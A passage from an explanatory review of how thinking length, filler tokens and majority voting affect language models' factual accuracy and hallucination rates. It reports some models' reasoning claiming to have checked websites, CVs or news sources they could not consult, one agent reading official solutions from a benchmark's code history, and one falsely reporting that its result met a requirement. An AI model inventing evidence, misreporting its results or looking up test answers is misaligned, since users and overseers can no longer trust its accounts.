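Deliberation might help just by giving the model more computation before it answers. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens add computation regardless of their content. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's deliberation with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and then had the model answer.

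This meaningless filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model to a more familiar mode. In one example, the model gave 2019 as the year in which the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the correct year, 2018, after its own deliberation, which contained no useful facts, and after the long filler, but not after the short one.

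With its own deliberation, the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified, measured on 975 of the 1,000 questions. Filler therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of the gain in ordinary accuracy. The content of the deliberation mattered more at higher *k*.

The model can process ready-made filler during prefill, so 2,000 tokens of filler should delay an answer much less than 2,000 tokens of deliberation. Gekhman and colleagues did not measure the delay. Inserting filler requires access to the part of the response where the model deliberates. People who run open-weight models have this access, but customers of closed models may not.

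On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Real deliberation also has limits, which depend on the content of the extra text as well as its length.

### Recalling related facts

When thinking about these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed candidate answers, mentioned related facts, or planned web searches it could not run. It rarely worked through a chain of logic. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts help, much as one memory can bring back another in people. They call this factual priming.

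Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the facts stated during deliberation improve a model's answers. They used a language model to extract the facts from each piece of deliberation and remove any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered with deliberation off, with either the remaining facts or filler of the same length in its prompt. It did considerably better with the facts. When the researchers put the list of facts where the deliberation would normally go, results on EntityQuestions matched those of full deliberation, although the list was much shorter.

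Gekhman and colleagues give the example of a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Answering directly, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. When it deliberated, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. They then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with deliberation off. It again answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

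A list of nine kings is an unusually strong hint because the model only has to continue the series. A fact more loosely related to the answer may help less. But the average result doesn't depend only on such strong hints. In a stricter version of the test, Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact that mentioned the answer, and the remaining facts still did better than filler.

### Invented facts in the deliberation

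The model recalls these related facts from the same memory it uses for its answers, so some of them are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 pieces of deliberation per question. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every fact in the deliberation was correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

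Much of this difference probably comes from the questions, because a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and flawed deliberation on the same question, using questions with at least ten examples of each. When they plotted the share of correct answers after flawed deliberation against the share after clean deliberation, the fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where a slope of 1 would suggest no effect. Accuracy was still lower after flawed deliberation, but the gap was much smaller than in the overall percentages. Even this comparison doesn't prove that the invented fact caused the wrong answer, since something earlier in the text could have led to both.

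Earlier text can cause a model to make factual errors. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes cases in which a model misstates a fact in the middle of its reasoning but gets it right when asked about it separately.

Gekhman and colleagues also used their stored samples to estimate how much more accurate a model would be if it avoided inventing facts. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 30.2% when they kept only the reasoning that stated any facts, and to 31.3% when all those facts also had to be correct. On EntityQuestions, it rose from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8% respectively. These gains are simulated. To achieve them when answering, a product would have to check each fact by searching the web, and it might be quicker to look up the answer. The numbers are more useful as a target for training, because a model that learned to recall correct facts would need no extra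 time.

### When deliberation spoils a correct answer

Deliberation can raise a model's average accuracy while still turning many correct answers into wrong ones. Wang and colleagues counted how often it corrected a wrong answer and how often it did the reverse. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, as a percentage of all questions. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Net gain |
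|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11.74 | 7.50 | 4.24 |
| Natural Questions | 9.42 | 8.12 | 1.30 |
| GSM8K | 5.99 | 0.88 | 5.11 |

In mathematics, deliberation corrected almost seven answers for each one it made wrong, but on Natural Questions it made about as many wrong as it corrected. When asked which country administers Christmas Island, a Qwen3 model correctly answered Australia at once, but after deliberating it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues found that when deliberation made an answer wrong, it often contained phrases such as "But wait" or "I'm getting confused". An isolated fact has no intermediate steps to check, so deliberating may just give the model another chance to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

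Chance explains some of the switching, but not all of it, and a second run without deliberation would show how much. To collect training questions for Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues sampled six answers to each question with deliberation and six without, then kept the questions on which one mode was nearly always right and the other nearly always wrong. Of 76,523 questions, 5,660 met this standard, including some on which direct answers were reliably better.

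Wang and colleagues call the spoiled answers hallucinations, but they graded abstentions as wrong, so in some cases the model may have become more cautious. Some evidence suggests that deliberation makes models less cautious. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qwen3 models had to find false statements in text. With deliberation on, they found more false statements on one of the tests and said "uncertain" less often. A similar change on closed-book questions could raise the hallucination rate even if accuracy rose.

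One remedy is for the model to deliberate only when it will help, but that is hard to predict from the question. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when Qwen3-8B should deliberate. With the classifier, Qwen3-8B averaged 26.6% accuracy over six tests, compared with 25.7% when it never deliberated and 27.6% when it always did.

Wang and colleagues had more success when they changed the model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model deliberates before each of several attempts at a question, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Wang and colleagues instead used groups of six attempts with deliberation and two without. When the direct answers score higher, they raise the average, so deliberation that leads to a wrong answer falls further below it. This training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy with deliberation to 29.6%, and its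 accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 4.6% to 9.0%. Responses stayed about the same length, so they took almost no extra time.

### The effect of training

Early reports disagreed on whether reasoning models hallucinate more. DeepSeek found that DeepSeek-R1 did better on SimpleQA after its reasoning training, while OpenAI found that its o3 model hallucinated more than the earlier o1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the disagreement to training methods. Some developers train a model to imitate examples of long deliberation and then apply reinforcement learning, while others use only one of these steps. The table gives some of the paper's results, again as accuracy in percent, with the earlier or non-reasoning model first.

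| Training for reasoning | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Imitation only | Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek-R1 version | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Imitation only | Llama-3.3-70B and its DeepSeek-R1 version | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

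All four models that had both steps improved on both tests, while most of the others got worse on at least one. Yao and colleagues found two faults that were more common in the wrong answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. It repeated the same mistaken line of thought in 17.8% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for a model that had both steps. Its final answer contradicted its own reasoning in 4.6% of them, compared with 1.0%.

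Most of these comparisons are between different models, so they mix the effect of thinking with the effects of different training. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, which they list as trained only by imitation, scored 5.2% on SimpleQA, down from 7.8% for the base model. But when Wang and colleagues tested the finished Qwen3-14B with thinking off and on, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from about 59% to 63% with thinking on. A model can therefore lose factual accuracy in reasoning training and still recall more when it thinks before answering. The comparison within the finished model is the relevant one for setting a time budget.

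It also matters whether a model was trained to reason before answering or is only told to. Calderon and colleagues told the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, to reason first. All but the smallest then answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer questions correctly on a consistent basis. The models trained to reason improved on both measures. The two groups differ in size and in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

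Models trained to reason before answering may not reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, because much of that training was in mathematics and code. Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy on factual questions by an average of 0.8 points but slightly lowered mathematics scores for three of their four models. They then trained gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning on trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. Its average reasoning length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, which adds about a tenth of a second at 100 tokens a second. On the much harder SimpleQA, the change from 3.5% to 4.1% was too small to distinguish from chance.

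Training can also improve direct recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models for answering correctly without deliberation, then tested them on facts that the training questions had not covered. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. The average relative gain across all models and tests was about 27%, more than the untrained models gained from a step-by-step prompt or from voting over 32 answers. As on the earlier tests, the models could already produce most of the answers before training, given enough attempts. One or two attempts after training often did as well as 16 or 32 before, but at 256 attempts the difference nearly disappeared. SimpleQA again showed no real improvement.

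Training could provide some of the accuracy that users now get by waiting longer for an answer. But the rewards used by Yang and colleagues, by Ma and Hewitt, and by Wang and colleagues all treated an abstention no better than a wrong answer, which encourages models to guess. All three studies report mainly accuracy, so it is unclear whether the hallucination rate fell too.

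## What a model gains by thinking longer

Letting a model think usually helps it recall facts, but letting it think longer adds much less. On closed-book questions, most tested models get about as many answers right after a few thousand tokens of thinking as after a few hundred. Several also give more wrong answers when they think longer, because they abstain less often.

### Longer thinking on closed-book questions

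The fullest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested 14 reasoning models between June 2025 and March 2026. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. One FRAMES question is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. None of the models could search.

The researchers lengthened deliberation in different ways for different models. For OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok-3 mini, they raised the effort setting. For Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, they raised the token budget, from 256 to 2,048 for Gemini and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude. They kept five small open-weight models going by adding "Wait", as Jurayj and colleagues did, up to 12 times per question.

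Accuracy mostly stayed flat when models thought longer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy on any of the tests. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3–5 points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort, although they wrote more than twice as much. The two Gemini models improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but not beyond that. Part of their gain came from no longer being cut off, as the 256-token budget often ended their reasoning before it was complete.

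The number of wrong answers changed much more. These are some of the results on SimpleQA.

| Model | Change in thinking | Change in hallucination rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | low to high effort | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | low to high effort | over +15 |
| o3-mini | low to high effort | +12 |
| GPT-5 | low to high effort | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 to 2,048 tokens | over +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | low to high effort | −4.4 |
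| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | average of 530 to 1,580 tokens | over −12 |

GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. At 100 tokens a second, a user would wait 30 seconds longer for each answer. The user would also get at least 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions, with no consistent gain in correct ones.

For GPT-5, the published figures allow a rough estimate of how good the extra answers were. At low effort it got 41.4% of the questions right and 14.9% wrong. Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score,

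F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*),

where *c*, *i* and *n* are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. GPT-5's F-score stayed at about 52% as its deliberation grew tenfold. With 9 points more wrong answers, that implies only about 2 points more correct ones. High effort was therefore worth choosing only if a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, even before counting the longer wait.

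### Fewer abstentions

To trace the new errors, Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that a model got wrong at one thinking length but not at the other. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort. On the other two tests, the share was over 85%. With longer thinking, the model had mostly started to guess at questions it had previously declined, and had rarely lost a correct answer.

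The two models whose hallucination rate fell with longer thinking mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped answering wrongly, it abstained on 93.1% and answered the rest correctly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, abstained on 88.8% of such questions. Neither model recalled much more, but a user may still prefer them with longer thinking because "I don't know" is usually better than a wrong answer.

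Some of this switching must be chance, since a model close to abstaining will sometimes answer and sometimes abstain. The researchers did not report a second run at the same length, which would have shown how much of it was chance. But chance cannot explain a net rise of 25 points on 800 questions.

Changing the prompt can have a larger effect than any of these changes in length, and it takes no extra time. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B got more than 90% of SimpleQA questions wrong, compared with 30.0% when it was also told to answer only if sure. Longer thinking didn't consistently reduce wrong answers under either prompt. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are harder to compare with the other models because the researchers left the instruction out for them in the main experiment, after finding that it made them decline most questions.

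### How a guess becomes a firm answer

The visible reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests why it abstains less at high effort. One SimpleQA question asks what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined to answer. At high effort, it tried 2008 and 2004 before reaching "maybe in 2005". It then wrote that it recalled seeing his name in a list of the 2005 Fellows, that his CV might mention the award, and that the association's website confirmed it. It answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

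None of this was evidence, because the model had no list, CV or website to consult. It had also stated early in its reasoning that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which ruled out the right answer. Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

On one FRAMES question, a model failed to follow up on a possible correction to its earlier reasoning. The task was to name the main villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. The model's reasoning used 2024 as the release year for *Wonderlands* and settled on a game from 2014. Much later, the reasoning raised the possibility of 2022, the correct year, which leads to *Borderlands 2* and its villain, Handsome Jack. The model abandoned that possibility within two sentences and answered "The Ark."

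Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly on a question about the size of a bail bond. With 256 tokens, its reasoning ended before it reached a figure, and it abstained. With 512 tokens, it described checking several news organizations, which it could not do. It then answered $2,000,000, but the reference answer is $3,000.

These cases show how an error can grow, but they are hand-picked, and Zhao and colleagues do not count how many of the new errors arose this way. They also measured where the answer first appeared in the reasoning when gpt-oss-20b answered SimpleQA questions wrongly. It appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This is earlier only relative to the total length, though Zhao and colleagues describe it simply as earlier. The reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about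 three times as many tokens. Most of the reasoning at high effort came after the model had first written down its eventual answer, so the model could have caught the error there but didn't.

### What computation cannot add

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why thinking longer has limits. They consider arbitrary facts, a term they take from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A question about an arbitrary fact has *m* equally likely answers, and neither the wording of the question nor knowledge of other facts helps to predict which one is correct.

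The argument measures knowledge in bits. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates, so picking one out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) is the number of bits that *B* provides about *A* on average. Let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model, *T* all the text it generates in response to the question, and *R* its final answer. Then the data-processing inequality gives

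*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*).

The final answer cannot contain more information about the truth than the text the model writes while thinking, and that text cannot contain more than the model does. For example, if two worlds differed only in the birthday of a minor botanist, which no training document mentions, training would produce the same model in both. Given the same question, that model would write the same text with the same probabilities in either world, however long it went on, so nothing it wrote could reveal which world it was in. The same limit applies to any method that only runs the model, including majority voting.

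Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

probability of not being correct ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + 1) / log₂ *m*.

When questions have 1,000 candidate answers, a model with 1 bit of information about the answer must fail on at least about 80% of them, because 1 − 2/9.97 ≈ 0.80. With 5 bits, it must fail on at least about 40%. Failures include abstentions. The bound is loose, because with no information it requires only 90% failures, while a blind guess fails 99.9% of the time.

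If accuracy has a ceiling, answering more questions must eventually produce more errors. The hallucination rate is at least the answer rate minus the ceiling on accuracy. With 1 bit and 1,000 candidates, the ceiling is about 20%, so a model that answers half of the questions gets at least 30% of all questions wrong, and one that answers 85% gets at least 65% wrong. That a model answers more questions when it thinks for longer is purely an observation and does not follow from the mathematics.

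The argument is sound for facts a model never learned, but it has little bearing on facts the model has stored and has trouble recalling. For a fully stored fact, *I*(*A*; *M*) is the whole 10 bits, and the bound allows perfect accuracy. A direct answer may contain far less of that information, and thinking could recover the rest. Zhao and colleagues accept this and distinguish questions where a model lacks information from those where it fails to use what it has.

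Their bound therefore explains less of their results than it may seem to. GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but still failed to recall some of them after thinking. The questions in FACTS Parametric are harder, but Wikipedia can answer them too, so GPT-5 has probably stored many of the answers it misses, and the bound doesn't explain those misses. It fits small models better. Qwen3-8B got less than 4% of SimpleQA questions right with thinking on or off, and may not have stored the answers to the rest.

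Real questions also differ from arbitrary facts because some answers are more likely than others. For example, a name may suggest a nationality. When one answer is much more likely than the others, a model can often be right without having learned the particular fact. The general form of the bound replaces log₂ *m* in part of the formula with entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the answer.

### Why the first few hundred tokens help most

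Thinking before answering often helps a great deal, even though it is also computation on a fixed model and so subject to the same bound. Zhao and colleagues also compared models with thinking off (or at OpenAI's minimal setting) and with thinking at the lowest setting they used. The table gives the SimpleQA results in percent.

| Model | Average tokens of thinking | Accuracy, off → on | Hallucination rate, off → on |
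|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 296 | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 |

GPT-5 doubled its accuracy and made fewer errors when its thinking effort was raised from minimal to low, which adds less than five seconds at 100 tokens a second. Raising the effort from low to high increased the share of wrong answers by 9 points and brought the hallucination rate almost back to its level at minimal effort. A comparison of only minimal and high effort would therefore show the gain in accuracy but miss the drop in errors at low effort.

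The simplest explanation is that a short stretch of thinking recovers most of the stored facts that thinking can recover. The remaining questions depend on facts the model never stored or can't recover by thinking, and on these, more text mainly gives it more chances to settle on a guess. The filler experiment by Gekhman and colleagues is consistent with this, since the benefit of filler also stopped growing beyond a certain length. They concluded that length is not a reliable guide to which pieces of reasoning to keep, because the best length is unknown.

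The content of a model's thinking may matter more than its length. After Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b on trivia, it did much better on TriviaQA with almost no extra thinking. A longer thinking budget gives a model with poor recall habits more room to repeat them.

Questions that need several facts differ because the model has to work out intermediate results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, it worked out the new birth year, ran out of tokens, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it finished the calculation and correctly answered Harold Wilson. On FRAMES, 71.5% of the errors that disappeared with this increase became correct answers. Here too, the gain came from letting the model finish, and more time after that may do nothing.

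### Effort levels in newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all replaced the models in that study. The factual results available for their newer models mostly compare neighboring effort settings near the top of the range, and the differences are small. On *AA-Omniscience* in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 56% of the questions correctly at high effort and 57% at extra-high. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis reports 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 at extra-high and 68% at max. These one-point differences could be due to chance.

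More effort does not always mean more errors at the highest settings. In the same rankings, Claude Opus 5.5 is most accurate at extra-high effort but has its best net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) at max. This suggests it gave slightly fewer wrong answers at max, perhaps because it abstained more.

None of these comparisons includes low effort, so they cannot show whether the newest models still guess more as effort rises from low to high. The trade-off between answering and abstaining remains. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, though this difference between versions could come from training rather than effort.

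### Tasks on which longer thinking does harm

On some tasks, accuracy falls as a model thinks for longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tests to elicit it in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right without thinking and 85–90% right with long thinking. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed steady on the first version and improved with longer thinking on the second.

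In another test, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more thinking, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. Giving the models a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues studied longer thinking in two ways. They asked models to think more and measured the effect, and they also sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. The most striking result, a drop in accuracy from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 on the fruit questions with five distractors, appeared only with the second method. That result does not prove that length caused the errors, because a confused model may write more. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the fruit questions fell with both methods, which is better evidence that longer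 thinking causes errors.

The tests were designed to find failures, and the same models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic problems however long they thought. But such distractions occur in practice, as when a search returns loosely related documents or a user pastes in a long email and asks a simple question about it.

Accuracy rises and falls less sharply on ordinary material. *MemoReason* (2026) tests reasoning about a supplied text that comes in a factual and a fictitious version. On the factual version, gpt-oss-20b scored 90.75% at low effort, 94.25% at medium and 92.67% at high. The fictitious version showed the same pattern at slightly lower scores, and both changes were larger than chance would readily explain.

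### Gains and losses on individual tasks

A model's average score can rise even when it fails some tasks it used to solve. Sun and colleagues checked for this on mathematics, science questions, programming and command-line work, none of which tests recall of single facts. At medium effort, Inkling solved 21 new science questions but failed five it had solved at low effort, for a net gain of 16. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to extra-high effort, it solved five new command-line tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

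More thinking may not have caused these losses. The agents attempted each task only once per setting, and when the researchers ran another programming test four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. Either way, a user who runs a task once cannot be sure that a higher setting will succeed where a lower one did.

Higher effort also made GPT-5.6-sol more likely to look up the answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, the code's history sometimes contained the official solution. The model read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent gain from thinking longer had come from looking up the answer.

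Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, but this did not always help. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3, so the extra checks added time without changing the outcome. In one DNA design task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the external test showed that it did not. The run at low effort passed.

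Sun and colleagues found that raising effort only after a failed check solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, for every model and test. The median saving in inference cost was 25.3% in mathematics and 41.5% on the science questions. This policy had the advantage of a second attempt and an outside check to trigger it. A closed-book factual question has no such check unless someone looks up the answer. Letting the models choose their own effort level from the task description was not consistently better than choosing at random.

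### Questions about images

Longer thinking can lead a model away from the evidence in an image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all five tests of perception. When the researchers varied the length of thinking, accuracy generally rose and then fell, and it peaked at shorter lengths for questions about what an image shows than for visual mathematics. On the perception questions, they tested only up to about 300 tokens of thinking, which takes about three seconds at 100 tokens a second, so accuracy could start to fall within that time.

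Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. The image's share of attention fell as the reasoning grew longer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found a similar shift from image to text in reasoning models compared with the models they came from. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) found that less than 4% of attention went to the image while the model wrote its answer. Hallucinations were about five times as common in steps where the model made loose associations as in ordinary steps. Falling attention is only suggestive evidence, because the image's share can shrink simply because there is more text, and a small share may still be enough for the model to use the image.

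Fang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Slower Isn't Truer*, wrote 5,000 prompts around incomplete or deceptive images and found that slow reasoning models were more likely than faster chat models to invent details that supported a false premise. They describe the slow models as following one line of thought deeply instead of considering several. This resembles what gpt-oss-20b did with the year 2005. However, the study compared different models, so it does not isolate the effect of thinking time.

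*CaveBench* (2026) isolates the effect of thinking longer, using 200 questions about physical apparatus that each require a model to get six steps right. From low to high effort, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 74.0% for OpenAI's Sol and fell from 15.5% to 8.0% for Google's Gemini. Sol's results also varied by type of apparatus, rising from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and falling from 70% to 50% on stress patterns in transparent materials. Each type had ten questions, so that fall is only two questions, while the rise on pendulums is six. The overall changes for both models are unlikely to be due to chance.

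## Sampling several answers and comparing them

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. A product can sample several answers and return the most common one, or treat disagreement as a sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On factual questions, voting adds little accuracy but reduces wrong answers, mostly because the model abstains more often. The samples can run in parallel, so the method mainly adds compute.

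### What a majority vote converges to

A majority vote counts the final answers of *n* samples and returns the most common one. As *n* grows, each answer's share of the samples approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote converges to the model's most probable answer, known as the modal answer. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the method's goal as finding the modal answer. That answer can be false, because the procedure doesn't check it against anything outside the model.

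Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. For odd *n*, the vote is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

| Chance that one sample is right | Vote of 5 is right | Vote of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |

Voting amplifies whichever answer the model favors, so it raises accuracy on questions where the model favors the right answer and lowers it where the model favors a wrong one. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, where the model favors right and wrong answers equally strongly, overall accuracy would stay at 50% for any odd number of votes.

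Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting over 64 sampled answers raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. These shares overstate the damage because they count even tiny falls, and a question that a model gets right 5% of the time can fall by at most 5 points. Still, some falls were large, up to 47 points.

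With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model gives the right year 40% of the time and two wrong years 30% each, the most common answer across many samples will be right. Errors are therefore much less harmful when they are scattered than when they repeat the same wrong answer.

### When samples share their errors

The 79% in the table assumes a 60% chance of success on every question. A real model that averages 60% does much better on some questions than on others. Suppose it has a 90% chance on half of them and a 30% chance on the rest, again with two possible answers. A single sample is right 60% of the time, a vote of 5 about 58%, a vote of 15 about 52%, and a very large vote 50%. So voting can lower the accuracy of a model that is right more than half the time overall. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that, with two possible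 answers, the error rate of a large vote approaches the share of questions on which a single sample is right less than half the time.

Researchers often summarize shared errors as an effective number of votes,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report from a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. No number of samples can be worth more than 1/*ρ*.

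Voting does harm in the example with 90% and 30%, even though this formula seems to predict a slight benefit (*ρ* is 0.375, so the ceiling is 2.7 votes). *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that the formula describes how precisely repeated samples measure a model's accuracy on a test. Whether a vote returns the right answer depends on which answer the model favors. Bay and Yearick analyzed published samples from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, on 500 mathematics problems, and found that the success rate on a given problem barely changed from one run to the next. The samples did not influence each other, but they came from the same distribution, and on many problems its most common answer was wrong.

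More varied samples might help. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) observed that repeated samples often follow nearly the same reasoning in slightly different words. They combined reasoning in words with reasoning written as a program and then run. The two methods tend to fail in different ways, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between two samples of one kind. This agreement let sampling stop after two answers on 78.6% of the mathematics and table problems. The approach does not carry over to single facts, which a program cannot calculate.

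Another option is to poll different models, but they share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that were accurate or came from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may explain part of the shortfall.

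### Finding a right answer and returning it

The 98.4% in the Colombian test measures coverage, the share of questions on which at least one sample is right. Coverage equals pass@*k* averaged over questions. Selection is the task of returning the right sample without knowing which one it is. Bay and Yearick compared coverage and selection on published samples for mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Samples per problem | One sample | Majority vote | Coverage |
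|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On MATH-500, the vote stopped improving after about 64 samples, while coverage kept rising. On almost half of the problems, the model produced a right answer but the vote did not return it. The vote reached 45% accuracy, even though the model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, because the wrong answers were scattered.

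Best-of-*N*, an alternative to voting, samples *N* answers, rates each with a scorer, and returns the highest-rated one. The scorer may be another model trained to judge answers or, for code, a test that runs what the model wrote. A perfect scorer would raise accuracy to the level of coverage, while one that only preferred common answers would do no better than a vote. Bay and Yearick place real learned scorers between these extremes.

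Best-of-*N* with a good scorer also needs fewer samples than voting. Huang, Zhang and colleagues cite a result for cases where the most common answer is right. If Δ is the gap between that answer's probability and the runner-up's, the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ² for voting and as 1/Δ for best-of-*N* with a perfect scorer. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for voting and doubles it for best-of-*N*.

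Such a scorer is hard to find for closed-book facts, because it must either have the fact stored or look it up. If the same model does the scoring, it draws on the same stored knowledge that produced the answers.

### Voting on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues tested voting as well as longer thinking. They took votes of 1, 5, 10 and 15 samples from five models on SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric. Accuracy barely changed for most models. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained about 1 point from the first five samples and nothing from the next ten, while o3-mini gained nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, gaining 4 points with 15 samples.

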